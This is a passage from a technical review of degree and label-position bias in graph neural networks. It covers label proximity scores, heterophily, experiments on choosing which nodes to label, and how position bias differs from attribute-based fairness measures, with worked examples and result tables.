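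That explanation can't apply to closeness, which takes many different values. Ma and colleagues also found no clear trend for closeness, PageRank or betweenness (the share of shortest paths that pass through a node). The positive correlations with closeness in *Marginal Nodes Matter* came from models that used random vectors instead of real features. With real text, closeness seems to matter less.

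### The label proximity score

The shortest path to a labelled node is a crude measure, because it ignores how many paths there are and how many other labelled nodes are nearby. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, proposed the label proximity score instead. (They are not the team behind *Marginal Nodes Matter*.) The score of node i is

LPS_i = Σ_j P_ij, with P = (I − (1 − α)Ã)^(−1),

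where j runs over the labelled nodes, and Ã is the GCN filter without self-links. P is the matrix of personalised PageRank, which adds up walks of every length between two nodes and multiplies a walk's contribution by 1 − α for each link. A small α lets distant labelled nodes count for more.

The following scores for the seven-node graph use an α of 0.1. The last column gives each node's average score when that node is unlabelled and every other node has a 5 per cent chance of being labelled.

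| Node | Links to C | Score if only C has a label | Links to G | Score if only G has a label | Average score, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.88 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| B, D | 2 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| E | 2 | 0.91 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| F | 3 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.37 |

Moving the only label from C to G halves the scores of A, B and D and nearly triples F's score, although no link has changed.

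The score also depends on degree. A is as far from G as F is from C, but A's score is higher. In the last column, where the position of the labels averages out, A still scores 1.8 times as high as B. Ã contains the same square roots as the GCN weights, so a node's average score is roughly proportional to the square root of its degree. When most nodes have labels, the score is therefore largely another measure of degree.

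Han, Shi and colleagues tested a GCN, APPNP and label propagation on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with 5 labels per class, 20 labels per class and 60 per cent of each class labelled. They divided the test nodes into seven groups by score, by degree and by path distance. The models usually classified nodes with higher scores more accurately, and this trend was more consistent across models and networks than those for degree and path distance. Path distance was a poor predictor of accuracy on CiteSeer, where linked papers share a topic less often.

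They also measured how much accuracy varied between groups on two of the networks. These are the standard deviations in percentage points, weighted by group size:

| Network and model | By score | By degree | By path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, label propagation | 13.8 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Cora, GCN | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Cora, APPNP | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| CiteSeer, label propagation | 23.4 | 13.7 | 7.4 |
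| CiteSeer, GCN | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| CiteSeer, APPNP | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Label propagation has the largest differences in every column, as expected of a method that uses only the links and the known labels. The accuracy of the two neural networks depends much less on where the labels are.

The comparison with degree is less clear. On Cora, accuracy varied most between the groups based on the score, but on CiteSeer the accuracy of both neural networks varied more by degree. The score could still have a more consistent trend, since a large spread can come from irregular ups and downs, but the CiteSeer result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the score is more strongly related to accuracy in general.

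Han, Shi and colleagues also report that degree bias is weak in APPNP, which they attribute to its ability to capture the structure of the whole graph. A node with one link can draw on many others through that link if the model reaches far enough. The Cora figures support this, with a spread by degree of 4.4 points for APPNP and 5.7 for the GCN, but on CiteSeer APPNP's spread is slightly larger than the GCN's.

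### Networks with several types of node

*Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2025) extended the label proximity score to networks with more than one type of node. One such network, DBLP, links authors to papers, and papers to terms and venues. The task is to predict each author's research field, and only authors have labels.

Zhang's version of the score is calculated in nearly the same way, but it weights links by the types of node they join. A link gets more weight if it joins two types with few links between them, or two nodes of the same type. Zhang trained HAN, an attention network for graphs with several types of node, and sorted the nodes into seven groups by degree and by score. On DBLP and on IMDB, a network of films, directors, actors and keywords, degree predicted accuracy poorly. The score generally had a strong rank correlation with accuracy,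 and differences between groups shrank as the share of labelled nodes rose.

Degree should do worse here because an author in DBLP has links only to papers, which never have labels. The chance of a labelled neighbour is therefore zero at every degree. The nearest labelled node is at least two links away, and the number of authors at that distance depends on how many co-authors each paper has. An author with one paper and ten co-authors is more likely to be near a label than an author with three solo papers.

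Another advantage of the new score is that, unlike degree, it has adjustable weights. On ACM, where papers also link directly to other papers, the score performed poorly at a labelling rate of 1 per cent until Zhang added the extra weight for links between nodes of the same type.

### Changing which nodes have labels

If distance from the labelled nodes contributes to the accuracy gap, labelling different nodes should change the gap, even if the model and the graph stay the same. To test the effect of an uneven choice, Ma and colleagues picked one class as the dominant class and drew 15 of its 20 training nodes from the most central 10 per cent of nodes. For every other class, they drew 15 of the 20 from the least central 10 per cent. The remaining five in each class came from its other nodes. They repeated this with degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank as the measure of centrality.

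The graph neural networks wrongly assigned far more nodes to the dominant class than when training nodes were chosen at random. This happened in almost all settings on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, whichever class was dominant. The network that didn't use links showed no similar trend. Central training nodes have many test nodes nearby, and the model tends to give those test nodes the training nodes' class. However, the experiment measured false positives by class, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy peripheral nodes lost.

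Su and Wu (2024), in *On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how distance from the labelled nodes affects accuracy. They drew 30 random training sets with five nodes per class and ranked them by their average distance from the other nodes. On Cora, a GCN averaged 65.4 per cent accuracy with the ten most distant sets and 71.4 per cent with the ten nearest, a difference of about six standard errors. On Citeseer, the difference was 3.2 points, or about three standard errors. All the sets had the same number of labels per class, so the position of the labelled nodes in the graph probably explains both differences.

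They then chose the labelled nodes with their coverage method, which repeatedly adds the node farthest from all nodes chosen so far and so leaves few nodes far from a label. The accuracies below are for a GCN with 0.5 per cent of nodes labelled. The gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups of nodes one to five links from the training set.

| Labelled nodes chosen by | Cora: accuracy | Cora: gap | Coauthor CS: accuracy | Coauthor CS: gap |
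|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 37.1% | 13.2 | 57.8% | 16.2 |
| Degree | 40.9% | 12.5 | 51.5% | 18.2 |
| PageRank | 47.9% | 9.5 | 55.5% | 15.2 |
| Coverage | 49.0% | 8.2 | 61.8% | 14.3 |

Choosing labelled nodes for coverage gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap on both networks. Favouring high-degree nodes did worse than random selection on Coauthor CS, perhaps because hubs often share many neighbours, so labelling them leaves other parts of the graph without labels.

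The improvement on Cora may not all be due to distance. Labelling half a per cent of Cora gives about 14 labelled papers to cover seven topics. If the topics were equally common, a random set of 14 would miss any given topic 12 per cent of the time, and the model would then get every paper on that topic wrong. A set spread over the graph is less likely to miss a topic.

These experiments make it plausible that part of the degree gap comes from the choice of labelled nodes. The size of that part is unknown, because Su and Wu grouped nodes by distance, not by degree. One could estimate it by training on many random sets of labelled nodes and comparing the accuracy of the same single-link nodes with and without a labelled neighbour. Anyone who pays people to label data could reduce this part of the gap at no extra cost by spreading the labels out. Han, Shi and colleagues instead leave the labels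 where they are and change the graph, using a method called LPSL that equalises the scores.

### When most nodes have labels

With 60 per cent of nodes labelled, Han, Shi and colleagues found that every test node was within two links of a labelled node, and that differences in accuracy between their groups became less noticeable. At that rate, a node of degree 1 still has only a 60 per cent chance of having a labelled neighbour, compared with almost 100 per cent for a node of degree 10. Having a labelled neighbour apparently matters less when there are so many labels to train on.

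At even higher labelling rates, missing labels can explain very little of the accuracy gap. If 95 per cent of nodes have labels, only one in 20 nodes with a single link lacks a labelled neighbour. Even if lacking one lowered these nodes' accuracy by 20 points, it would add one point to the gap between degree 1 and degree 10. Yet Subramonian and colleagues trained on more than 95 per cent of the nodes in the Physics dataset and found a lower test loss for high-degree nodes.

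Ma and colleagues found something similar on OGBN-Arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers with more than half of them in the training set. Most test papers had a labelled neighbour, and accuracy fell with path distance only in the last two of 20 groups. But accuracy did fall as degree decreased, which it had not done on the small networks with few labels. On OGBN-Products, where over 60 per cent of test nodes had a labelled neighbour, accuracy showed no trend by degree. Plentiful labels therefore don't guarantee equal accuracy across degrees, and the remaining gap on networks such as OGBN-Arxiv must come mainly from other causes.

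## When neighbours belong to other classes

When all neighbours share a node's class, each extra link makes the prediction more reliable, because averaging over more neighbours reduces noise. In real networks some neighbours belong to other classes, so extra links can be useless or even harmful.

Take the noise-averaging example again, with two classes and a signal half the size of the noise. Its rule, which picks the first class if the neighbours' average is positive, assumes that neighbours share the node's class. If only a share h of them belongs to that class, the signal in the average shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5(2h − 1). For a node with d neighbours,

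error rate = 1 − Φ(0.5(2h − 1)√d).

| Same-class neighbours | Error rate at degree 10 | Error rate at degree 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 26% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 74% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |

When 70 per cent of a node's neighbours share its class, increasing its links from 10 to 40 lowers the error rate from 26 to 10 per cent. When only 30 per cent do, the same increase raises the error rate from 74 to 90 per cent, because the model's rule is wrong for these nodes and, with less noise, fewer predictions are correct by chance. At 50 per cent, the two classes cancel out, and the average over neighbours contains no information about the node's class at any degree.

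Breaking down error rates by degree can hide the fact that predictions get worse with degree for some nodes. Suppose that four-fifths of the nodes have 70 per cent same-class neighbours and the rest have 30 per cent. Going from degree 10 to degree 40 then lowers the overall error rate from 36 to 26 per cent, although predictions get worse for the fifth of nodes with mostly other-class neighbours.

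### Learning an opposite pattern

The errors in the 30 per cent row come from the rule, not from a lack of information. A model that picks the second class when the average is positive would have error rates of 26 and 10 per cent, the same as in the 70 per cent row. A graph neural network can learn this reversed rule by giving the neighbours' features negative weights.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two colours. One class has blue features, the other has red, and every node's neighbours all belong to the opposite class. Averaging over the neighbours swaps the colours, but the classes remain just as easy to tell apart.

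The reversed rule works only if most nodes follow the same pattern, because all nodes share one set of weights. In the network where four-fifths of the nodes have mostly same-class neighbours, training would produce the ordinary rule, which would misclassify most of the remaining fifth.

A second layer can also help when a large majority of neighbours belong to other classes. In a two-class graph where 10 per cent of each node's neighbours share its class, 82 per cent of two-step walks end at a node of the starting node's class (0.1² + 0.9²). This falls to 58 per cent when 30 per cent of neighbours share the node's class, and to 50 per cent when half do. Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, call this weakness in the middle the "mid-homophily pitfall". They prove that the best clusters for carrying class signals over several links are those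 with a single class and those with two classes in which every link joins one class to the other.

With more than two classes, a low share of same-class neighbours need not be misleading. Suppose there are five equally common classes, 30 per cent of a node's neighbours share its class, and each of the other classes accounts for 17.5 per cent. The node's own class is the most common among its neighbours, so the ordinary rule of predicting the most common class works. But researchers usually call a node or network heterophilic if the share of same-class neighbours is below one half.

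### How the effect of degree depends on the mix

Hevapathige and colleagues worked out how the mix of neighbours changes the effect of degree. They consider two classes and a layer that averages a node's features with those of its neighbours. If a node has d⁺ neighbours of its own class and d⁻ of the other, the distance between the class averages is multiplied by

α = (1 + d⁺ − d⁻) / (d + 1).

A negative α means the classes have swapped places. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 1/(d + 1) of its original value, so it multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by α²(d + 1). If this factor is above 1, the classes are easier to separate after averaging than with the node's own features alone.

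| Degree | All neighbours of the same class | All of the other class | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.4 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 41 | 37 | 0.02 |

Averaging helps at every degree when all neighbours share the node's class, and it helps high-degree nodes most. If all neighbours belong to the other class, a single neighbour cancels the node's own signal. At degree 3, averaging neither helps nor hurts, and at degree 40 the result is almost as good as with same-class neighbours. A strongly heterophilic network can therefore also have a steep degree bias.

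When a node's neighbours are evenly mixed between classes, they add no information about its class and dilute the information in its own features, so well-connected nodes have the highest error rates. In the example with two classes, using only a node's own features gives an error rate of 31 per cent. Averaging them with those of evenly mixed neighbours raises it to 44 per cent at degree 10 and 47 per cent at degree 40. A model that keeps the node's own features separate, such as GraphSAGE, can avoid most of this increase by giving the neighbours little weight.

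The factor contains the square of α, so it counts a reversed signal as fully usable. This is correct only if the classifier has learned to reverse the signal for that node.

Hevapathige and colleagues tested these predictions with a GCN on artificial networks. Accuracy stayed high when nearly all links joined nodes of the same class and when nearly all joined nodes of different classes, but dropped in between. In a strongly heterophilic network, accuracy improved when nodes with one or two links skipped the averaging but fell when well-connected nodes skipped it.

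Results on real networks are consistent with this. In Texas and Film, two heterophilic networks, most nodes have only one or two links, and a GCN with adjustable depth did better when some nodes could skip averaging. In Chameleon, where most nodes have more links, it did better when every node averaged at least once.

### Chameleon and Squirrel

Subramonian and colleagues found no clear advantage for high-degree pages in Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages classed by traffic. They explain this with prediction homogeneity, the part of their error bound that measures how strongly the nodes around a page indicate its true class. They argue that prediction homogeneity is closer to zero for high-degree pages in these networks, which offsets the benefit of a more varied neighbourhood.

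In a one-layer model with plain averaging, the summed collision probability is 2 at degree 1 and approaches 1 as degree rises, so a varied neighbourhood can at most double the ratio R that determines the bound. R also depends on the square of the summed homogeneity, so a sum 30 per cent closer to zero is enough to cancel that gain.

Heterophily alone doesn't push homogeneity towards zero. The model that Subramonian and colleagues analysed has separate weights for each walk length, so it can reverse the signal from direct neighbours without reversing the signal from the page's own features. The neighbours would then be strong evidence for the right class even if none of them belonged to it. With five traffic levels, the links in Chameleon and Squirrel are probably too mixed for this to work well.

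Duplicate pages could also partly explain the missing degree bias, because Subramonian and colleagues used the full Chameleon and Squirrel networks. A model can easily classify a test page if the training set contains its copy. A GCN classified 41 per cent of Chameleon pages and 39 per cent of Squirrel pages correctly in Hevapathige and colleagues' experiments, which used versions without duplicates. Mao and colleagues reported 75 and 58 per cent for a GCN on random splits of the two networks, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

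Accuracy can fall as degree rises, as it did on AmazonRatings in the head–tail benchmark. *MLGIB* (2026) describes a similar decline on Delve, a network whose nodes can have several labels, and attributes it to irrelevant messages from additional neighbours. That is plausible, but well-connected nodes may also have more labels to predict, which would make them harder for any model to classify.

### Comparing graph networks with classifiers that ignore links

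If a model does badly on some nodes, message passing may be harming them or just helping them less than other nodes. Comparing the model with a classifier that ignores links can show which is happening.

Mao and colleagues compared a GCN with two such classifiers, an ordinary neural network and GLNN, on PubMed, Ogbn-arxiv, Chameleon and Squirrel. GLNN is trained to imitate the predictions of a graph neural network but uses only a node's own features when it classifies. They included it because an ordinary network can be 20 points less accurate than a GCN overall, which would make the comparison uneven.

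They grouped the test nodes by their share of same-class neighbours. On PubMed and Ogbn-arxiv, both classifiers that ignored links beat the GCN on nodes with a share below 40 per cent, while the GCN was better on homophilic nodes. Message passing therefore lowered accuracy on nodes whose neighbours were mostly from other classes. On the two Wikipedia networks, the pattern was often reversed, and the GCN did worse on homophilic pages. On Chameleon, however, the ordinary neural network was less accurate than the GCN in every group.

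In a harder test, Mao and colleagues trained the models only on nodes with the network's usual pattern and tested them on the rest. On PubMed, for example, the training papers had mostly same-class neighbours and the test papers mostly other-class neighbours. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | PubMed | Ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random split | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
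| GCN | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Network without links | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| GLNN | 67.5 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 47.0 |

The GCN lost between 26 and 38 points compared with a random split. On PubMed, ignoring the links would have avoided almost half of that loss. On the other three graphs, the ordinary neural network without links did worse than the GCN, and GLNN was at most 4 points better. Only the PubMed result is strong evidence of harm in this test.

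Mao and colleagues also extended Ma and colleagues' theorem on distance from the labelled nodes. In their version, the upper limit on a group's error also rises with the difference between its share of same-class neighbours and that of the labelled nodes. Most labelled nodes follow the network's usual pattern, so the limit is higher for nodes that don't. But the theorem assumes that all groups have the same distribution of degrees, so it doesn't explain differences between nodes with many connections and nodes with few.

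### Rare or heterophilic?

On PubMed, heterophilic nodes, whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, are also rare, and either property could make them hard to classify. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, tried to separate the two effects. On five datasets, they trained six graph neural networks and one neural network that does not use links, running each combination 30 times.

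In PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, the rare nodes are those where less than 25 per cent of neighbours share the node's class. In the three heterophilic datasets, the rare nodes are those where at least 75 per cent do (at least 50 per cent in Roman-empire). If rarity were the problem, models should do worse on the rare nodes in all five datasets.

The table shows how far the score on the rare nodes fell below the score on the whole test set. The score is macro-F1, which weights every class equally, and Ness and colleagues adjusted it for differences in the mix of classes. A negative number means the rare nodes were easier to classify.

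| Dataset | Rare nodes have | Network without links | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | few same-class neighbours | 19.7 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | few same-class neighbours | 10.6 | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Roman-empire | many same-class neighbours | −2.2 | −9.6 | 10.6 |
| Amazon-ratings | many same-class neighbours | −18.5 | −50.9 | −32.4 |
| arxiv-year | many same-class neighbours | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

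Rare heterophilic nodes were much harder to classify than average, while rare homophilic nodes ranged from much easier to moderately harder. Ness and colleagues conclude that heterophily explains the difficulty about equally well whether heterophilic nodes are rare or common.

The network without links also did worse on the rare nodes, with a gap more than half as large as the GCN's on PubMed and almost a third as large on ogbn-arxiv. A medical paper that mostly cites papers on another disease probably has unusual text too, and no change to message passing would fix that. But the network without links still scored higher on these nodes than all six graph neural networks, so message passing did make predictions for them worse.

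The three heterophilic datasets are a weaker test of rarity than they seem. The classes in arxiv-year are five ranges of publication years, chosen to be about equally common, so about 20 per cent of a paper's neighbours would share its class if links were random. The actual average is 29 per cent, which means a paper's own class is overrepresented among its neighbours. Training should therefore not produce a reversed rule that would fail on homophilic papers. The same is probably true of Amazon-ratings, where the average is 38 per cent. Only Roman-empire, at 5 per cent, has nodes whose neighbours are clearly unlike them, and the sign of the gap there depended on the model. Rare homophilic nodes could still be hard to classify in a network where links consistently join opposite classes, as the example with two colours predicts.

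A further experiment by Ness and colleagues tested more directly whether neighbours' classes matter. Without retraining the models, they rewired links so that each selected rare node exchanged one neighbour for another of a different class. Compared with the same amount of rewiring that left the class shares among neighbours unchanged, scores rose on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, where the exchange added a same-class neighbour, and fell on arxiv-year, where it removed one. Every node kept its degree, so the number of neighbours can't explain the difference.

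### What retraining the last layer recovered

Message passing may erase the information that a model needs to classify heterophilic nodes, or the model may keep the information and draw the boundary between classes in the wrong place. Ness and colleagues tested this by freezing most of a trained model and retraining the rest with more weight on whichever group had the highest loss. They retrained either the last layer alone or the whole classification head, a small network that follows message passing and doesn't use the links. For comparison, they also retrained the entire model in the same way. These are the macro-F1 scores on the rare PubMed nodes, in per cent:

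| Model | Original | Last layer retrained | Head retrained | Everything retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.2 | 53.7 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 53.2 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| ACM-GCN | 55.7 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 65.8 |

For GraphSAGE, retraining the last layer achieved 71 per cent of the improvement from retraining everything; for the GCN, it achieved 21 per cent. Retraining the head brought both models close to the full improvement, so their representations still contained much of the necessary information. For ACM-GCN, a model designed for heterophilic networks, most of the improvement required changes to message passing.

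Seventeen combinations of model and dataset gave results clear enough to interpret. Retraining the last layer recovered more than 70 per cent of the full improvement in eight of them, and retraining the head did so in 13.

Even full retraining left the rare nodes almost 20 points below GraphSAGE's original score of about 88 per cent on the whole PubMed test set. Better scores on rare nodes also often came with worse scores on the others. The method needs the true classes of each training node's neighbours, including some that a real user wouldn't know, so it can help diagnose the problem but isn't a practical remedy.

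### Harm and help by degree

Neither Mao and colleagues nor Ness and colleagues grouped nodes by degree, but a small neighbourhood is more likely to be misleading by chance. If each neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of sharing a node's class, the chance that most neighbours belong to other classes is 20 per cent for a node with one link, 10 per cent with three links and 0.6 per cent with ten.

In the two-class example, the error rate for a node without links is 31 per cent. If the node has one neighbour and the model averages the two, the error rate falls to 24 per cent when the neighbour shares its class and rises to 50 per cent when it doesn't. The average is 29 per cent, so message passing helps single-link nodes slightly overall but makes predictions much worse for the one in five whose neighbour belongs to the other class. With ten neighbours, the average error rate is 16 per cent.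 About 12 per cent of these nodes are worse off than without links, but for most of that 12 per cent the error rate rises only to 33 per cent.

In *Glance for Context*, Loveland, Yang and Koutra (2025) compared a GCN with a fine-tuned language model on the real networks Cora, PubMed and Arxiv23 (a citation network of computer science papers). The GCN's features also came from a language model, so both had good information about the text. In their plots, the fine-tuned model tends to do better on papers with fewer links than their neighbours and on papers whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes.

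They also selected 15 per cent of the test papers in different ways and replaced the GCN's predictions for them with the language model's. The table shows the net gain in correct predictions per 100 selected papers.

| Papers selected | Cora | PubMed | Arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fewest links | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewest links relative to their neighbours | −7 | 4 | 5 |
| Smallest share of same-class neighbours | 11 | 30 | 14 |

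Selecting low-degree papers was hardly better than selecting at random for finding papers that a GCN handles worse than a language model, even if low-degree papers have more errors overall. (The difference of five on Cora comes from only 102 papers.) Selecting papers with the fewest same-class neighbours was far better, although that requires knowing the true classes.

However, the language model also used links, because Loveland and colleagues included the text of up to five direct neighbours and a sample of papers two links away in its input. If message passing harms a paper because its only neighbour is off topic, the same neighbour may also have caused the language model to misclassify it, in which case the comparison would understate the harm to low-degree papers.

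## How bias by position differs from bias by personal attributes

Most research on fairness in graph neural networks concerns personal characteristics such as gender, race or age. A model has attribute-based bias if it treats groups defined by these sensitive attributes differently. The usual measures of this bias don't involve a node's position in the network.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

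Suppose a job site uses a network of professional contacts to predict which of 100 men and 100 women are suitable for a position. Of these, 50 men and 30 women are actually suitable. The model picks 50 men, of whom 45 are suitable, and 25 women, of whom 18 are suitable.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction:

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|.

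Here ŷ is the predicted class, where 1 is the favourable class, and s is the group. The model predicts class 1 for 50 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly belong to the favourable class, y = 1:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|.

The model finds 90 per cent of the suitable men and 60 per cent of the suitable women, a gap of 30 points.

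A perfect model would pick 50 men and 30 women. Its equal-opportunity gap would be zero, but its parity gap would be 20 points, and it could close that gap only by rejecting suitable men or accepting unsuitable women. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) mentions this as the main objection to statistical parity, and mentions as an advantage of equal opportunity that it allows a perfect classifier. However, equal opportunity assumes the labels are correct. If "suitable" means "similar to people whom recruiters hired in the past", and those recruiters favoured men, a model can have no equal-opportunity gap and still repeat their bias.

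### Personal attributes and network positions

Unlike gender, which is an attribute of the person, degree depends on how the network was recorded. If a job site imports a user's address book, the user's degree may double overnight. Anyone who has the graph can also compute degree, whereas Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad2Fair* that privacy rules often make sensitive attributes unavailable. They looked for traces of the missing attribute in the training gradients of misclassified people. The two groups' gradients hardly overlapped in a German credit dataset but overlapped completely in Pokec-z, a social network, so these gradients are not a reliable substitute for the attribute.

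Degree also varies along a scale, so the size of a gap depends on which degrees one compares. In the earlier noise-averaging example, the error rate was 31 per cent with one neighbour, 24 per cent with two and 2 per cent with 16. The gap is therefore 7 points between nodes with one and two neighbours, and 29 points between nodes with one and 16. Some sensitive attributes, such as age, also vary along a scale, but fairness studies often split them into two groups.

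Statistical parity makes sense as a fairness measure only when people want to be in a particular class. A loan applicant wants the label "low risk", but a paper doesn't benefit from being labelled "databases" rather than "user interfaces". For topic labels, the harm is the error itself, so studies of degree bias mostly compare accuracy. In other tasks, low-degree nodes can still receive fewer favourable decisions. One example is link prediction, which can be used to recommend contacts. Earlier work cited in *Networked Inequality* (2023) found that link predictions are often more accurate for low-degree nodes, but the paper itself examines how a GCN's scores favour people who already have many links. Someone with few contacts could therefore get accurate predictions and still rarely be recommended to others.

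The two biases also enter a model at different points. Attribute bias can come from labels that record past discrimination, from features that stand in for the attribute, and from links between nodes. Position bias comes largely from how much information a node's neighbourhood provides about its class. In *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023) argue that filtering group information out of finished representations can't remove degree bias, because it doesn't change how the model aggregates information from neighbours.

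### How links spread a sensitive attribute

Deleting the gender column from the features does not hide gender from a graph neural network if people tend to link to others of the same gender. Suppose a remaining feature, such as the wording of a profile, differs slightly between two equally large groups. It averages +0.25 in one group and −0.25 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. A guess from a person's own profile would get the group right 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of everyone's neighbours belong to their own group, the average over d neighbours gives the right group with probability

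Φ(0.25 · 0.8 · √d),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is 58 per cent with one neighbour, 79 per cent with 16 and 95 per cent with 64.

Averaging cancels noise in the group signal just as it does in the class signal. In this example, both class and group are easiest to infer for well-connected people, while a single link reveals little about a person's group. Being able to infer the group leads to biased predictions if the group also correlates with the training labels, because using the group signal then helps the model fit those labels.

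*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies the links most likely to spread group information this way. A link counts as bias-prone if it joins two people of the same group and either touches a hub or belongs to a triangle. Hubs pass information to many neighbourhoods, and information in a triangle can circulate back to where it started. Lu and colleagues call the result "structural bias", a term that is easy to confuse with degree bias. Guo and colleagues, for example, use "structural fairness" to mean equal accuracy on high-degree and low-degree nodes.

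### Correcting one bias can leave the other

Now suppose the job site has 50 well-connected men, 50 poorly connected men, 50 well-connected women and 50 poorly connected women. In each group, 20 people are suitable.

Model 1 works equally well for men and women. In each well-connected set, it finds 18 of the 20 suitable people and wrongly accepts 3 others. In each poorly connected set, it finds 14 and wrongly accepts 7. Model 2's results do not vary with degree. It finds 18 of the 20 suitable people in each set of men and 12 in each set of women, and wrongly accepts 3 people in every set.

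| Gap in percentage points | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, men and women | 0 | 12 |
| Equal opportunity, men and women | 0 | 30 |
| Statistical parity, high and low degree | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity, high and low degree | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy, high and low degree | 16 | 0 |

Model 1 would pass an audit by gender, and Model 2 would pass an audit by degree. Even a test of statistical parity by degree would not detect the problem in Model 1, because the people the model wrongly accepts offset those it overlooks.

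A remedy for attribute bias shows why such a split can arise in practice. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, modify APPNP, the model that first predicts from features and then spreads the predictions over the graph. After each spreading step, they shift the representation of every node v in group k:

h_v* = h_v + h̄ − h̄_k,

where h̄ is the average over all nodes and h̄_k the average over the group. Afterwards all groups have the same average. On Pokec-n, another part of the Pokec social network, this cut the parity gap from 6.6 points to 0.2, while accuracy fell only from 67.7 to 67.3 per cent.

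The shift is the same for every member of a group, regardless of degree, so it does not change the differences between the group's hubs and its peripheral members. The spreading steps still weight links by degree, as a GCN does, but no step in the method targets the differences between high-degree and low-degree nodes. In their ethics statement, Kariotakis and Konar warn against extrapolating their results to other notions of fairness, including degree-based fairness, which they say they did not address.

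Their theory nevertheless connects the two biases. Their upper limit on the parity gap depends on the distance between the group averages and on how much representations vary within each group, and having few neighbours can increase that variation. Suppose everyone in the noise-averaging example belongs to the second class, and members of one group have one neighbour each while members of the other have 16. Both groups have the same average representation, yet the model puts 31 per cent of the poorly connected group and 2 per cent of the other in the first class, a parity gap of 29 points. If the first class is the favourable one, the poorly connected group gets more favourable decisions, although all of them are errors.

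A correction for attribute bias could also widen the degree gap. In training, Lu and colleagues drop each bias-prone link with a probability of 10 to 30 per cent and otherwise give it less weight. They tried degree cut-offs for a hub between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so roughly half of all nodes can count as hubs. In the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G, the median degree is 1, so with a cut-off at the median every node would count as a hub. At a drop rate of 30 per cent, a node whose only link is bias-prone loses all its neighbours in three out of ten draws, while a node with ten such links loses them all about six times in a million. Comparing accuracy by degree with and without the correction would show whether it lowers accuracy for low-degree nodes.

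### Education and banned workers on Tolokers

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of bias on Tolokers, the network of crowd workers in which the task is to predict who was banned. For the demographic test, they compared workers with and without higher education. These are the results for eight methods, none of which included a correction for bias:

| Method | AUC, % | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | AUC gap |
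|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.8 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| GAT | 70.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| BGRL | 80.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| GraphMAE | 68.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| GFT | 72.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| GIT | 76.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| UniGraph2 | 69.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 9.1 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a random banned worker a higher risk score than a random worker who was not banned, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUC gap is the difference in AUC between the two education groups.

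The four methods with the smallest parity gaps also have the four lowest AUCs. GraphMAE and GFT probably have small parity gaps because they label almost everyone "not banned", as their head–tail results also suggest. A model that gives everyone the same label satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity perfectly. The AUC gap doesn't depend on the threshold between the two labels. For GraphMAE it is almost 12 points, so the model ranks workers in one group much less reliably than in the other.

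If class 1 is "banned", the equal-opportunity measure compares the share of banned workers that the model correctly flags in each group. It doesn't count workers who are wrongly flagged, although they have the most to complain about because being banned is an unfavourable outcome. Guo and colleagues describe it as a measure of equalised odds, which would also cover these errors, but their formula doesn't include them.

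On Tolokers, GAT had a much smaller parity gap by education than GCN (1.2 points against 9.0) but a larger accuracy gap by degree (11.3 points against 8.8, both in favour of poorly connected workers). This is weak evidence that the two biases vary separately, since the degree gaps largely reflect different ban rates.

### Applying the group measures to degree

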